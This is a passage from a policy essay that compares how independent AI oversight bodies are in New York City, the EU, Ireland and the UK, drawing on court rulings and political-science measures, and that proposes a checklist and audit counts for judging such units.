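The council approved an amended bill by 48 votes to 0 on November 25, 2025, with two members absent. It became Local Law 188 of 2025, according to *Local Laws of 2025*, a list on intro.nyc, which tracks the council's legislation. The new Office of Algorithmic Accountability had more demanding duties than in the original proposal. *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), also on intro.nyc, summarizes the final version, which made the office responsible for "corrective action" as well as assessments and public complaints.

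When it announced the vote, the New York City Council (2025) said two companion bills would require the office to set basic standards for agencies' use of AI and publish a list of the systems it had assessed before deployment. The bills became Local Laws 193 and 195. The list would make it easier for a journalist to notice that an agency had launched a tool without an assessment.

The announcements and summary describe the office's duties, but not which part of the city government will host it or who can dismiss its director. The council's sponsors called it "independent", but that label doesn't answer either question. The original bill had the technology commissioner create the office and the mayor appoint its director, but the council may have changed either rule before the vote. Readers should check the final wording of Local Law 188 on both points before treating the office as independent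 from the technology office.

John Paul Farmer, the city's chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked whether City Hall would give the office real power and include it in important decisions. He also wanted reviews to be quick enough for agencies and flexible enough to allow experiments with low-risk tools. Whether this happens depends partly on the mayor, whatever the law requires.

A separate bill from May 2026, described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an office in the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to handle complaints about AI that violates consumer protection laws. The department's commissioner would appoint the office's director. The bill would place AI oversight in a department with little reason to promote the technology, but the office would mainly protect consumers and would not test the city's own software.

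### The missed deadline and the comptroller's audit

The city had to create the new office by June 2026. Gutiérrez's staff expected that the change of mayor might cause delays and began a memo for Mamdani's team in November 2025. The deadline passed anyway, and City Hall and the technology office did not give City & State details of their progress.

The budget may partly explain the delay. New York's fiscal year begins on July 1, so the money for the office's six posts probably arrived after the deadline for opening it. Gutiérrez also said talks with the new administration's technology officials were encouraging. One of those officials, Rashida Richardson, is a civil rights lawyer who has studied the harms of AI. The delay may therefore have been ordinary slowness rather than an attempt to avoid oversight.

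In August, a follow-up audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, showed how much work the office had to do. DiNapoli's original audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance. Its sample of agencies included the police, schools, buildings and child welfare departments. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April 2026.

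DiNapoli credited the city with defining AI, publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI, setting up a steering committee and starting a process to assess risks. But it still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, consistent standards for all agencies and a formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

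These findings weaken the technology office's 2024 argument against a new office. It had objected partly because it was building its own risk-assessment process, but about 18 months later agencies could still treat part of that process as optional. The technology office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

The audit also shows the value of an outside reviewer. State Comptroller DiNapoli is elected separately, so neither the mayor nor the technology commissioner could stop him from publishing. But after three years, the city had carried out only part of the advice. An auditor who returns every few years can describe the general problems, while a permanent office could check the fraud software before it affects anyone.

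As of the end of August, City Hall's latest statement was that the office was moving ahead and had six positions in the budget. There was no public evidence that the office had opened. Staff may have started work without an announcement, but the office is meant to take complaints from residents, and it is of little use to them until they know how to reach it.

New York's two setbacks had different causes. In 2022 the mayor used reorganization power, and no statute required the council's agreement. By 2026 the council had passed a statute, but the city could miss the deadline without any obvious immediate consequence. The council could have arranged for the comptroller or the investigation commissioner to take complaints until the office opened. It could also have barred agencies from launching new high-risk tools after the deadline without an independent assessment, giving them a reason to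 want the office open.

A ban like that could delay useful software for reasons its developers cannot control. The council could reduce the delay by allowing an outside auditor to do the assessment until the office opens.

New York's experience cannot prove that placing an oversight unit inside another agency makes it less honest. The algorithms officer lost the post in a wider reorganization, and by the end of August the new office had published no findings that anyone could suppress. Nor can the city's experience show that the mayor or the technology office delayed the new unit on purpose. The office's first adverse report on a tool that City Hall wants to keep would provide stronger evidence, especially if it concerns the technology office's own software.

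## Independence rules in Europe and the AI offices under them

Unlike the American center and New York's office, European data protection authorities are covered by a general legal standard of independence. European Union law requires each member state to let these authorities, which enforce privacy rules against companies and governments, act "with complete independence". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase in three cases between 2010 and 2014. Each case concerned a government's power over its own data protection authority, which is much like a commissioner's power over an algorithm office.

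### What "complete independence" means

In Germany, data protection authorities that supervised public bodies answered only to parliaments, while state governments scrutinized those that supervised companies. The European Commission, which can sue member states for breaking EU law, objected to that scrutiny. Germany replied that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they supervised, and that state scrutiny was the administration checking its own work.

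The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defense in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It reasoned that an independent body can normally act freely, "without taking any instructions or being put under any pressure", and that the word "complete" rules out indirect influence too. It also said that a government might not be neutral about a private company's use of data. The government may be the company's business partner, want its data for tax or police work, or favor it because the local economy depends on it. An enterprise ministry that wants an AI developer to invest in the country has a similar economic interest.

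The Court held that the Commission had to show only a risk of political influence, not actual interference by a state government. The risk was enough because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its overseers, which the Court called "prior compliance". The Court also held that an authority must remain above any suspicion of partiality. Prior compliance closely resembles the docility that the LSE researchers described among British evaluators, and a rule that required proof of it would protect very few people.

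Germany also argued that democracy requires officials to answer to a minister who answers to parliament. The Court of Justice rejected this argument, noting that parliament or the government can still appoint an authority's leaders, legislators can define its powers and demand reports, and judges can review its decisions. In 2026, the US Supreme Court accepted an argument about the president similar to Germany's.

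The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the Commission in the case. It read the ruling to mean that an authority must not be part of government at all (EDPS, 2010). Two years later, the Court had to decide how much an authority could still share with a government department.

### The Austrian authority that shared its staff

Austria's Data Protection Commission is the closest of the three to a nested unit. The law made its six part-time members independent and free from instructions. One of them, the managing member, ran the daily business and was a federal official who had always come from the Federal Chancellery, the department of the head of government. The rest of the office's staff also worked for the Chancellery, even though the Commission was supposed to supervise the Chancellery's use of data.

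In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union objected to three links between Austria's data protection authority and the government.

| Link to the government | Austria's defense | The Court's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A civil service superior supervised the managing member | The superior could not give instructions about the authority's work, and control over promotion made no difference | The hope of promotion could lead to prior compliance |
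| The office's staff were Chancellery officials | They followed the authority's instructions in their work | Part-time members depend heavily on their staff, who worked for a department under the authority's supervision |
| The chancellor had a right to information about all of the authority's work | The right kept a democratic link to parliament and gave the chancellor no influence | The right was unconditional and covered everything |

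Austria already had a ban on instructions, probably the first protection most reformers would ask for. The Court called the ban essential but not sufficient. By the same reasoning, the city's algorithm office would fail the test if the commissioner wrote its head's performance review, even if the law barred the commissioner from telling the head what to find.

The Court was less strict about money, saying that an authority does not need a separate budget and can come under a ministry for budget purposes, as long as the way it gets its staff and equipment does not compromise its independence. A department may therefore carry the unit's costs in its accounts but should not manage its staff. The Court's position on budgets seems too lenient, given how much the US Treasury shrank the Office of Financial Research through its budget. EU law has since become stricter. The General Data Protection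 Regulation, which replaced the older privacy law in 2018, gives each authority a separate public budget and the right to choose its own staff.

A commissioner has legitimate reasons to know what the algorithm office is doing. The Court objected to an unlimited right to information, so a city could give the commissioner the office's accounts, work plan and finished reports, but not its drafts or the names of staff who had spoken to the auditors.

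The ruling is a legal judgment about risk. The Court did not ask whether the Austrian authority had ever been lenient with the Chancellery, and the judgment gives no evidence of how often shared staff change a finding. It is useful to anyone designing an oversight unit because the judges heard a government's best defense of each link and still considered all three dangerous.

### A reorganization that ended a term early

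András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. At the start of 2012, when a new constitution took effect, Hungary replaced the supervisor's office with a new authority, and Jóri had to leave almost three years early. The president appointed someone else, proposed by the prime minister, to lead the authority for nine years.

Hungary argued that it was free to choose the structure of its watchdog. It said that both the old supervisor and the new authority could work without instructions, and that EU law protected the independence of the work, not one person's right to the job. Hungary also said that Jóri had not wanted to lead the new body.

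In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that a country may change how its supervisor is organized but held that it must let the current head finish the term. Otherwise, every head would work under the threat of a convenient restructuring and might defer to the government to avoid one. Hungary's new authority had essentially the same tasks as the old supervisor and took over its unfinished cases, so the restructuring did not justify ending the head's term early. Hungary could not rely on its constitution to excuse the breach either.

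A city's rule on mergers can protect the head of its algorithm office in the same way only if the head has a fixed term, because the Court was enforcing protections that Hungarian law already provided.

The judgment came in April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended. The Court declared that Hungary had broken EU law but did not order it to reinstate Jóri. Hungary had pointed out that it could reinstate him only by removing the new head early, which would repeat the violation. The case is therefore more useful as a warning to other governments than as a remedy for a head who has already been removed.

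### The weaker wording of the AI Act

The EU AI Act, the union's main law on AI, came into force in 2024. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Its wording is weaker than the data protection standard. It omits the word "complete", does not expressly ban instructions from ministers and does not limit the dismissal of an authority's head. It also links independence to the objectivity of the authority's work, which is closer to the independence Austria offered than to what the Court required.

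The AI Act also lets each country organize its authorities to suit its own needs. Ireland's 2025 list of authorities includes its enterprise minister, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament. A minister cannot be independent of the government, so this choice would be very hard to defend under the German ruling.

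The difference might be smaller in court. In the German case, the judges took the ordinary meaning of independence to include freedom from instructions before they considered the word "complete", and a campaign group could argue that independence means the same in the AI Act. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority for personal data and not for AI, so designers should not assume that judges will read the stricter standard into the AI Act.

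The act applies the stricter standard to some of the most sensitive uses. Countries must assign supervision of high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts to a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Ireland chose its Data Protection Commission. A police force's face-matching tool may therefore have a more independent supervisor than software that screens job applicants.

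In 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lynch and Davis list the main changes as a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, later deadlines, and lighter treatment of AI in machinery. None of these alters the independence clause, but the later deadlines mean it will take longer to see how well the clause works. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the new starting dates for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Software that can stop someone's benefits would probably count as high-risk, so a European city could use it until then without meeting those rules.

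When the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it also wanted to move some supervision from national authorities to its own AI Office, mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This transfer would affect independence more than a new deadline would, because Article 70 covers national authorities, not the Commission.

### The European AI Office

The Commission set up the European AI Office in January 2024 through an internal decision, before the AI Act became law. It put the office in its technology directorate, which also funds AI research and promotes the European AI industry. Within the office, some units enforce the act while others support innovation. The act defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission, so the office has no separate legal existence.

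The Commission appoints the AI Office's director, a senior Commission official without a protected term. The office is funded from the EU budget, partly through a program that also pays for the spread of digital technology. The technology directorate therefore has some influence over the office's staff and resources.

The AI Office sits inside the European Commission but has a strong enforcement role. Only the Commission can enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, and it relies on the office to do so. The Commission can demand documents and test a model, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

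The Commission's own lawsuits are a strong argument against the arrangement. It sued Austria because officials in a government department could supervise and promote a watchdog's staff, and the AI Office's staff are in much the same position. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. A commissioner in difficult trade talks might prefer the office to delay a fine.

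Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the EU treaties require the Commission to be completely independent of national governments, so France or Germany cannot order the AI Office to spare a local company. Developers can challenge a fine in court. The Court of Justice has also long limited how much discretion the EU can give a separate agency, so a standalone AI regulator might have had weaker powers. And the Commission has enforced competition law for decades while making industrial policy.

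These replies better explain why the Commission has the power than why the technology directorate should manage the people who use it. The treaties protect the Commission from national governments but do not protect the AI Office from the commissioners. The Commission already has separate directorates for competition enforcement and industry, and it could separate AI enforcement from AI promotion in the same way without creating a new agency. The act does provide one outside check, a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The office has had enforcement powers for only a few months, so its record is still too short to settle the dispute.

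### Ireland's dispute over its AI office

The Irish government planned to divide enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators, with a central office to coordinate them. By September 2025 it had named 15 authorities, including the central bank and the railway regulator. It planned to put the central office in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, whose responsibilities include attracting business to Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters.

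The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected in October 2025. It told a parliamentary committee on AI that the office needed to be an independent body with its own budget and commissioner, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025). RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* adds that the group wanted something similar to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has the stronger European protections.

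The committee had asked for less in its December 2025 report, which accepted that the department would house the office. According to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes 85 recommendations*, another law firm's briefing, the committee wanted the office to have enough independence, expertise and money to prevent conflicts between supporting industry, using AI in government and enforcing the rules. In May 2026 the country's human rights commission warned another committee that the draft law could still leave oversight "insufficiently independent" and short of resources, according to IHREC's *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity* (2026).

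On June 9, 2026, the AI committee took a firmer position, calling for a standalone state agency with its own budget instead of a unit of the department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the broadcaster RTÉ.

Eight days later, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) announced a bill that would make the AI Office of Ireland an "independent statutory body". The president signed it on July 21, and the act took effect on July 31, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. The timing suggests that officials had drafted much of the bill before the committee reported, so its call may have had little effect on the text.

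The critics got a separate legal body, but the minister kept considerable influence over it. The table follows Lynch and Davis's account of the bill the government published in June. The final act has the same number of parts, sections and schedules, but legislators may have changed some of the wording.

| Subject | What the bill provided | What the minister can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The Office is independent in its functions but must obey written directions to follow government AI policy | Steer its work on innovation and public awareness, but not fines or the coordination of other regulators |
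| Board | The minister names the first seven members, and later ones need a recommendation from the public appointments service | Choose the whole of the first board, and remove a member on certain grounds |
| Chief executive | The board appoints and can remove the chief executive | Name the first one, consent to later ones and give a view on any removal |
| Staff | The Office needs approval from the enterprise minister and the public spending minister | Keep the Office small |
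| Outside access | The Office reports every year, but freedom of information covers only its general administration | Nothing directly, but outsiders cannot request its files on a particular case |

The rules on directions limit the minister more than they may first appear to. The minister must put each direction before parliament, so an attempt to steer the Office would leave a public record, unlike the informal White House reporting line in the United States. The minister also cannot give directions on fines or coordination, which partly separates promotion from enforcement. Even so, a data protection authority that had to obey such directions would almost certainly fail the German test. The Office must also take government policy into account in all of its work, even without a direction.

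During drafting, the minister gained more control over the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can develop and test AI before selling it. The AI Act requires each country to set one up. Under the government's February outline, the Office would have written the procedures for the Irish sandbox. The June bill instead let the minister make regulations on matters such as which applicants may use it.

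The Office also has a dual mandate. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), which introduced the first chief executive, Paul Byrne, lists four main tasks for the Office, including to "drive AI innovation and adoption". The announcement did not give the Office's budget, which was part of what the committee had demanded. Spain, which set up the EU's first dedicated AI supervision agency, also gave that agency the job of supporting innovation. An office can be moved out of a department and still have conflicting duties if lawmakers assign them to it.

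For now, the Office mostly coordinates other regulators and keeps a register of banned AI practices and serious incidents. Matheson understands that the government intends to make it a market surveillance authority, the act's term for a body that enforces the rules on AI systems. Under the act, each country's official contact point is meant to be such an authority, which may explain the plan. Enforcement would make the conflict with the Office's promotional role more serious, because it might have to investigate a company it had encouraged to expand in Ireland.

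The Office would also need clear permission to publish its findings. Under the bill, anyone who disclosed the Office's confidential information without authorization could face up to five years in prison. Some secrecy is necessary when companies hand over their code, but cautious staff might withhold an error rate if they were unsure whether it was confidential.

The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reports that the government made the appointments in August. In November, music industry witnesses told a parliamentary committee that people abroad saw Ireland as soft on AI because it relies on technology companies. One member of parliament called the remarks "fairly charged", and the committee planned to question the department, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). This is weak evidence about the Office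 itself, because the witnesses were describing a reputation, their industry is in dispute with AI developers over copyright, and the Office was less than four months old.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has published far more than Ireland's Office, although it has far less legal protection. No statute sets out its duties, gives its director a term of office or requires it to publish anything. It grew out of a government task force in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry and encourages the rest of government to use AI.

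In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, so the department was seeking help from a company whose models its own institute tests.

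Kyle said in late 2024 that the government would legislate to put the institute at arm's length from ministers. By August 2026 it had not, and such a promise is easy to postpone when the institute seems to be working well without independence.

Parliament has examined the government's approach, but no law entitles it to regular reports from the institute. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and asked the next government to name any that refused. In September 2026 another committee found that the government had focused on the benefits of AI for growth, although it had taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises the lack of a single body to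 coordinate AI regulation. The institute does not fill that gap because it tests models and has no regulatory role.

The institute has published many unwelcome results. In May 2024 it reported that basic tricks could get past the safeguards of every model it had tested for this, though it did not name the models. Later that year it and its American counterpart jointly published tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a December 2025 report that drew on tests of more than 30 models, the institute said its experts had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. It also gives away its testing software, so outsiders can run similar tests without its permission.

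This record shows that a nested unit without legal protection can do good technical work and publish some bad news. The unit also survived a change of governing party in July 2024, although American research links such changes to a higher risk of closure. Its large budget may explain some of its output.

But most of the bad news was about companies, so ministers had little reason to hide it. A report on how easily people can misuse AI helps a department that presents itself as serious about security. Unlike the city's algorithm office, the institute has rarely had to criticize its own department's software. The 2025 change of focus also moved it toward risks that ministers wanted to discuss and away from subjects such as bias, where the government's own systems might have done badly.

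The US center had a similar legal position and also published its tests, until officials reportedly told it to pause in June 2026. The comparison suggests that political support can sustain such a unit for years, and that outsiders may not notice how much the unit depends on that support until it ends. Two institutes are too few to show how often this happens.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the published reports whether the institute has withheld an awkward result, because it has tested more than 30 models and named only some of them publicly. The institute could reduce this doubt without a new law by publishing a list of every model it has tested, with the date and a short reason for withholding any findings.

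## Scoring a unit's independence on paper and in practice

As the British and Irish cases suggest, anyone judging an oversight unit has to examine its legal position and its conduct separately. Political scientists have measured the legal position of hundreds of agencies, and their results help to choose and weight the questions for a checklist.

### Inferring independence from legal provisions

Nobody can observe an agency's independence directly, just as a teacher cannot observe how much chemistry a student knows. The teacher infers the student's knowledge from exam answers. A simple mark counts the correct answers, giving every question equal weight.

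A latent (hidden) variable model also uses the pattern of answers to estimate how informative each question is. Suppose students who do well on the rest of the exam nearly always get question 5 right, while weak students nearly always get it wrong. Question 5 then gets a large weight. If strong and weak students do equally well on question 9, it reveals little about their knowledge of chemistry and gets a weight near zero. The model can also estimate how hard each question is.

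Researchers measure independence much as a test measures students' ability, with agencies as the students and legal provisions as the questions. A protection that only the best-protected agencies have works like a hard question. However, the weights are based on which provisions tend to appear together, so they don't show whether a provision has ever stopped a minister from suppressing a report.

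Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, applied this method to 175 regulators around the world, in sectors such as energy, telecoms and food safety. They surveyed the regulators online about their governing laws and avoided the word "independence" in case it encouraged flattering answers. The replies of twenty European competition authorities mostly matched their statutes. Regulators in richer countries were more likely to respond, so the results may not apply to the poorest countries.

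Four items from a widely used index turned out to be poor measures of formal independence:

- who appoints the agency's head
- who appoints its board members
- how much it must report to the legislature
- whether it is the only regulator in its sector

The index scored appointment by the legislature higher than appointment by the government. In the survey, however, regulators with government appointees had, if anything, more of the other protections. Hanretty and Koop point out that a cabinet with a parliamentary majority may control both kinds of appointment. Regulators that had to report to the legislature also tended to have more independence, although the index counted this duty as a restriction.

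Whether an agency was the only regulator in its sector had almost no connection with its other protections. This supports Hanretty and Koop's complaint that many indexes confuse independence with power. The number of powers an agency has does not determine whether it uses them freely or as the minister wishes.

The length of board members' terms was the most informative item. The protections that indicated the most independence were full control over internal organization and a term of more than six years for the head. Silence in a law was harder to interpret. A regulator whose law did not mention dismissal could be more independent overall than one whose law had weak dismissal rules, perhaps because lawmakers never expected anyone to interfere.

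A city should still care who appoints the head of its algorithm office. Hanretty and Koop suggest that appointment may affect independence in practice, and under American law whoever appoints an official can usually dismiss them too.

### Two dimensions in US agencies

*What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) records 50 legal and structural features of 107 US federal agencies and 214 bureaus within them. It uses the law in force in 2013, whereas many earlier studies used the law that founded each agency. Congress often changes these founding laws, and has amended the Energy Department's more than 40 times.

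Selin scored each agency on the two dimensions that Bednar later used. One covers how leaders are chosen and dismissed, the agency's location, and whether a statute requires it to exist. The other covers political review, including whether the agency can avoid White House review of its budget and rules, raise its own money, or go to court without the Justice Department. Selin chose this division on theoretical grounds, and a statistical check on six of the features broadly supported it. On both dimensions, the average agency scores zero and one point equals one standard deviation.

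| Agency | Limits on choosing and dismissing leaders | Limits on political review |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 0.89 | 2.77 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |
| NASA | 1.82 | −0.12 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | −0.59 | −0.47 |

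NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration have nearly opposite profiles, although neither is an independent commission. The National Transportation Safety Board, which left its department so it could criticize other agencies, scores well on both dimensions. The last agency in the table scores below average on both. It took over offshore safety when the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service.

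The federal testing center did not yet exist in 2013. Its parent institute scored close to average, but that score reflects the institute's own statute. Many bureaus with no basis in the US Code scored around −0.7 for leadership and −0.5 for review, and the center would probably score about the same.

Some of the scores look wrong. Selin lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission among six bureaus whose members had for-cause protection, but its leadership score is −0.40. In the model, a duty to get outside approval for policies also counts as a sign of independence. Selin explains that Congress may use such duties to get information about agencies that are otherwise independent. The duty appears alongside independence, but adding one to a city law to protect an office would be a mistake.

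### Comparing law with conduct

Selin tested the scores against a survey of nearly 2,400 federal executives from 2007 and 2008. The executives rated how much influence the White House and each party in Congress had over their agency's policies, on a scale from 0 to 4. The comparison covered 86 agencies and adjusted for their size, political leaning and the number of congressional committees overseeing them.

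Executives reported less White House influence in agencies with stronger limits on political review. With other factors held at their averages, the model predicts a White House influence score of 3.7 for an agency structured like the White House drug policy office and 2.5 for one structured like the Federal Reserve. Limits on choosing and dismissing leaders made no clear difference.

This is a reason to give review limits more weight on a checklist. It is weaker evidence that protecting the head is useless because, as Selin acknowledges, a president who has installed a loyal head may not need to apply pressure that the staff would notice. The survey measured perceptions, and agencies with stronger review limits may differ in other ways. The published version of *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2015) also examines how an agency's independence can change over time.

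Gilardi and Maggetti compared sixteen European regulators and concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In Sweden, the competition authority acted more independently than its legal position would suggest, while the financial supervisor had strong legal protection but less independence in practice.

Legal protection could still make independence in practice more likely. Gilardi and Maggetti estimated that a 0.10 increase in the formal score was associated with a 0.037 increase in the practical score. But the standard error was larger than the estimate, so the data were consistent with either no relationship or a one-for-one relationship. Hanretty and Koop's revised measure of formal independence had a correlation of 0.34 with the practical scores, compared with 0.23 for the older index. Formal independence would therefore account for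 about 12 percent of the variation in the practical scores instead of 5 percent, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

Older regulators tended to be more independent of politicians in practice. Regulators with strong legal protection also tended to be independent in practice where several political bodies could block a decision, probably because divided politicians find it harder to control an agency. Regulators active in European networks were more independent of the industries they regulated. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that such networks provide expertise and allies.

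National AI institutes have begun to work together in a similar way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint testing exercises among ten institutes. A ministry may find it harder to suppress a result when a foreign partner also has the data.

Independence does not guarantee good work. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but critics blamed it for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

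### A ten-item checklist

The questions below come from the design choices discussed so far. The five structure items roughly match Selin's leadership dimension, and the five review items cover ways a superior can control the work itself. The list leaves out who appoints the head because of Hanretty and Koop's finding. It also leaves out the powers to fine companies or block a launch, because these measure power rather than independence.

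The answers for New York are based on the original 2024 bill, except that the office now has a basis in law. Those for Ireland are based on the June 2026 bill. The final laws may differ.

| Question | Group | Federal testing center | New York City's office | UK institute | Ireland's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it outside any department with deployment goals? | Structure | No | No | No | Yes |
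| Does a statute or charter create it? | Structure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does its head have a fixed term? | Structure | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Does the law limit the reasons for dismissing its leaders? | Structure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the law set a deadline for replacing its head? | Structure | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Does the law forbid outside instructions about its work? | Review | No | No | No | No |
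| Does the law protect its budget from its superiors? | Review | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Can it hire without its superiors' approval? | Review | No | No | No | No |
| Does it have a legal right to the records and systems it needs? | Review | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Does the law require it to publish its findings? | Review | No | Yes | No | No |
| Total "yes" answers | | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total with review items counted twice | | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

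New York and Ireland tie when every item counts once. New York moves ahead when the review items count double, because its duty to publish is the only review protection that any of the four units clearly has. Selin's survey results support giving these items extra weight, but they don't show that the weight should be double. Hanretty and Koop criticize other indexes for choosing weights in much the same way.

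The totals treat "unclear" as "no", which lowers Ireland's score. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose leaving out items that lack enough evidence for an answer and reporting how many remain. Scored this way, Ireland has three "yes" answers out of six, or 50 percent, and New York has three out of ten, or 30 percent. Ireland stays ahead even when the review items count double, by 33 percent to 27 percent. The ranking of the two offices therefore depends as much on how missing information is treated as on the weights. Reading both final laws in full would resolve more of the uncertainty than adjusting the formula.

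The two units that scored zero have published model tests, while New York's office had shown no sign of opening by the end of August. The federal center had no legal protection even while it was publishing, so it would have scored zero both before and after the pause in June 2026. A low score means that officials could interfere without breaking a law, whether or not anyone has done so.

Low scores are not surprising for this kind of office. Gilardi and Maggetti report that European governments gave energy, telecoms and financial regulators more formal independence than food safety and environmental regulators. One likely reason is that they wanted to reassure investors. AI testing mainly protects the public, so governments may feel less pressure to make the testers independent.

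A total score can also hide one serious gap. An algorithm office could have nine "yes" answers but no right to publish, and residents might then learn nothing about the fraud software. A designer should look at the individual answers before the total, starting with those on publication and access.

The answers also leave out differences of degree. The Irish minister may direct the office's work on innovation but not its fines, yet the office gets the same "no" as one under complete ministerial control. The checklist does not measure whether a unit has the means to do its job, either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that funding for single projects cannot sustain independent evaluation, which also needs a permanent team, its own computing power and a multi-year mandate.

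### Counting what the unit does

An outside auditor, such as a city comptroller, can check whether an office uses its independence. The table lists six signs the auditor can count, though each can be misleading.

| Sign | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings published | The published share of all adverse findings in the unit's files | Staff may soften a finding before they record it |
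| Delay before publication | Days from the end of testing to publication, with good and bad results counted separately | Bad results may need more checking, or time for someone to fix a security flaw |
| Launches changed after review | The share of reviewed launches that the department delayed, altered or canceled | The changes may be trivial, or developers may have fixed the serious faults before the review |
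| Waivers granted | The share of covered tools with a waiver, and who asked for each one | A department can extend a deadline instead, or classify a tool as low-risk |
| Turnover of heads | How long each head served and why each one left | A compliant head may stay for years, and a good one may leave for higher pay |
| Posts left vacant | How long each funded post stays empty | The department can lower the vacancy rate by abolishing the empty posts |

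Suppose the algorithm office audits 18 tools in three years and finds a serious fault in nine of them. Its analysts describe three of these faults as minor because they expect the commissioner to be angry about them. The office publishes all six findings it recorded as adverse. Its publication rate is 100 percent, but the public learns about only two-thirds of the serious faults.

The auditor could detect this by giving a sample of the raw test results to outside experts and asking them to rate the faults without seeing the office's conclusions. If the experts regularly rate the faults as more serious than the office did, the analysts may be softening their reports. The analysts could also be less skilled than the experts, so the auditor should check whether the difference in ratings is larger for tools that the commissioner has publicly supported.

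An auditor can learn more from delays by comparing them with launch dates. If good results come out after 20 days and bad ones after 75, the extra time may have gone into careful checking. It is more suspicious if most bad results come out just after the department launches the tool.

In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about control over AI companies, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say the most informative count is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. They warn against scoring by the number of halted projects, because many halts could mean either alert reviewers or careless developers. Changed launches are ambiguous in the same way, so the auditor should also record why each launch changed and whether the change fixed the fault the office had found.

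A department can easily manipulate its waiver and vacancy rates because it controls the denominators. If an office has ten posts and four are vacant, its vacancy rate is 40 percent. If the commissioner abolishes the four vacant posts, the rate falls to zero without anyone being hired. The auditor should compare the number of people at work with the number three years earlier. For waivers, the auditor should count every high-risk tool that went into use without the full checks, whatever the department called the exception.

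The numbers will usually be small. If an office has nine adverse findings, withholding one lowers its publication rate by 11 percentage points. Several years of figures are therefore better than one, and the auditor should always publish the raw counts. Someone outside the department should keep the dates and definitions. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar recommendation for measuring how long companies take to build AI systems and how long they take to check them, because a company that keeps its own records could change both figures.

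Institutes that test companies' models also need a count of the times a developer refused access or provided it late. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to model details and demanded very quick results. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Britain does not require anyone to tell Parliament when a developer declines to provide a model before its release. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate this figure for the UK institute. They also cannot calculate its publication rate, because it has not named every model it has tested.

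The federal center already shows two of the signs. It lost two directors in four months, and its public reports stopped. Both are consistent with political control, but the reasons are disputed or unexplained. New York's and Ireland's offices are too new for any of the six counts to mean much.

### Independence criteria in two papers from 2026

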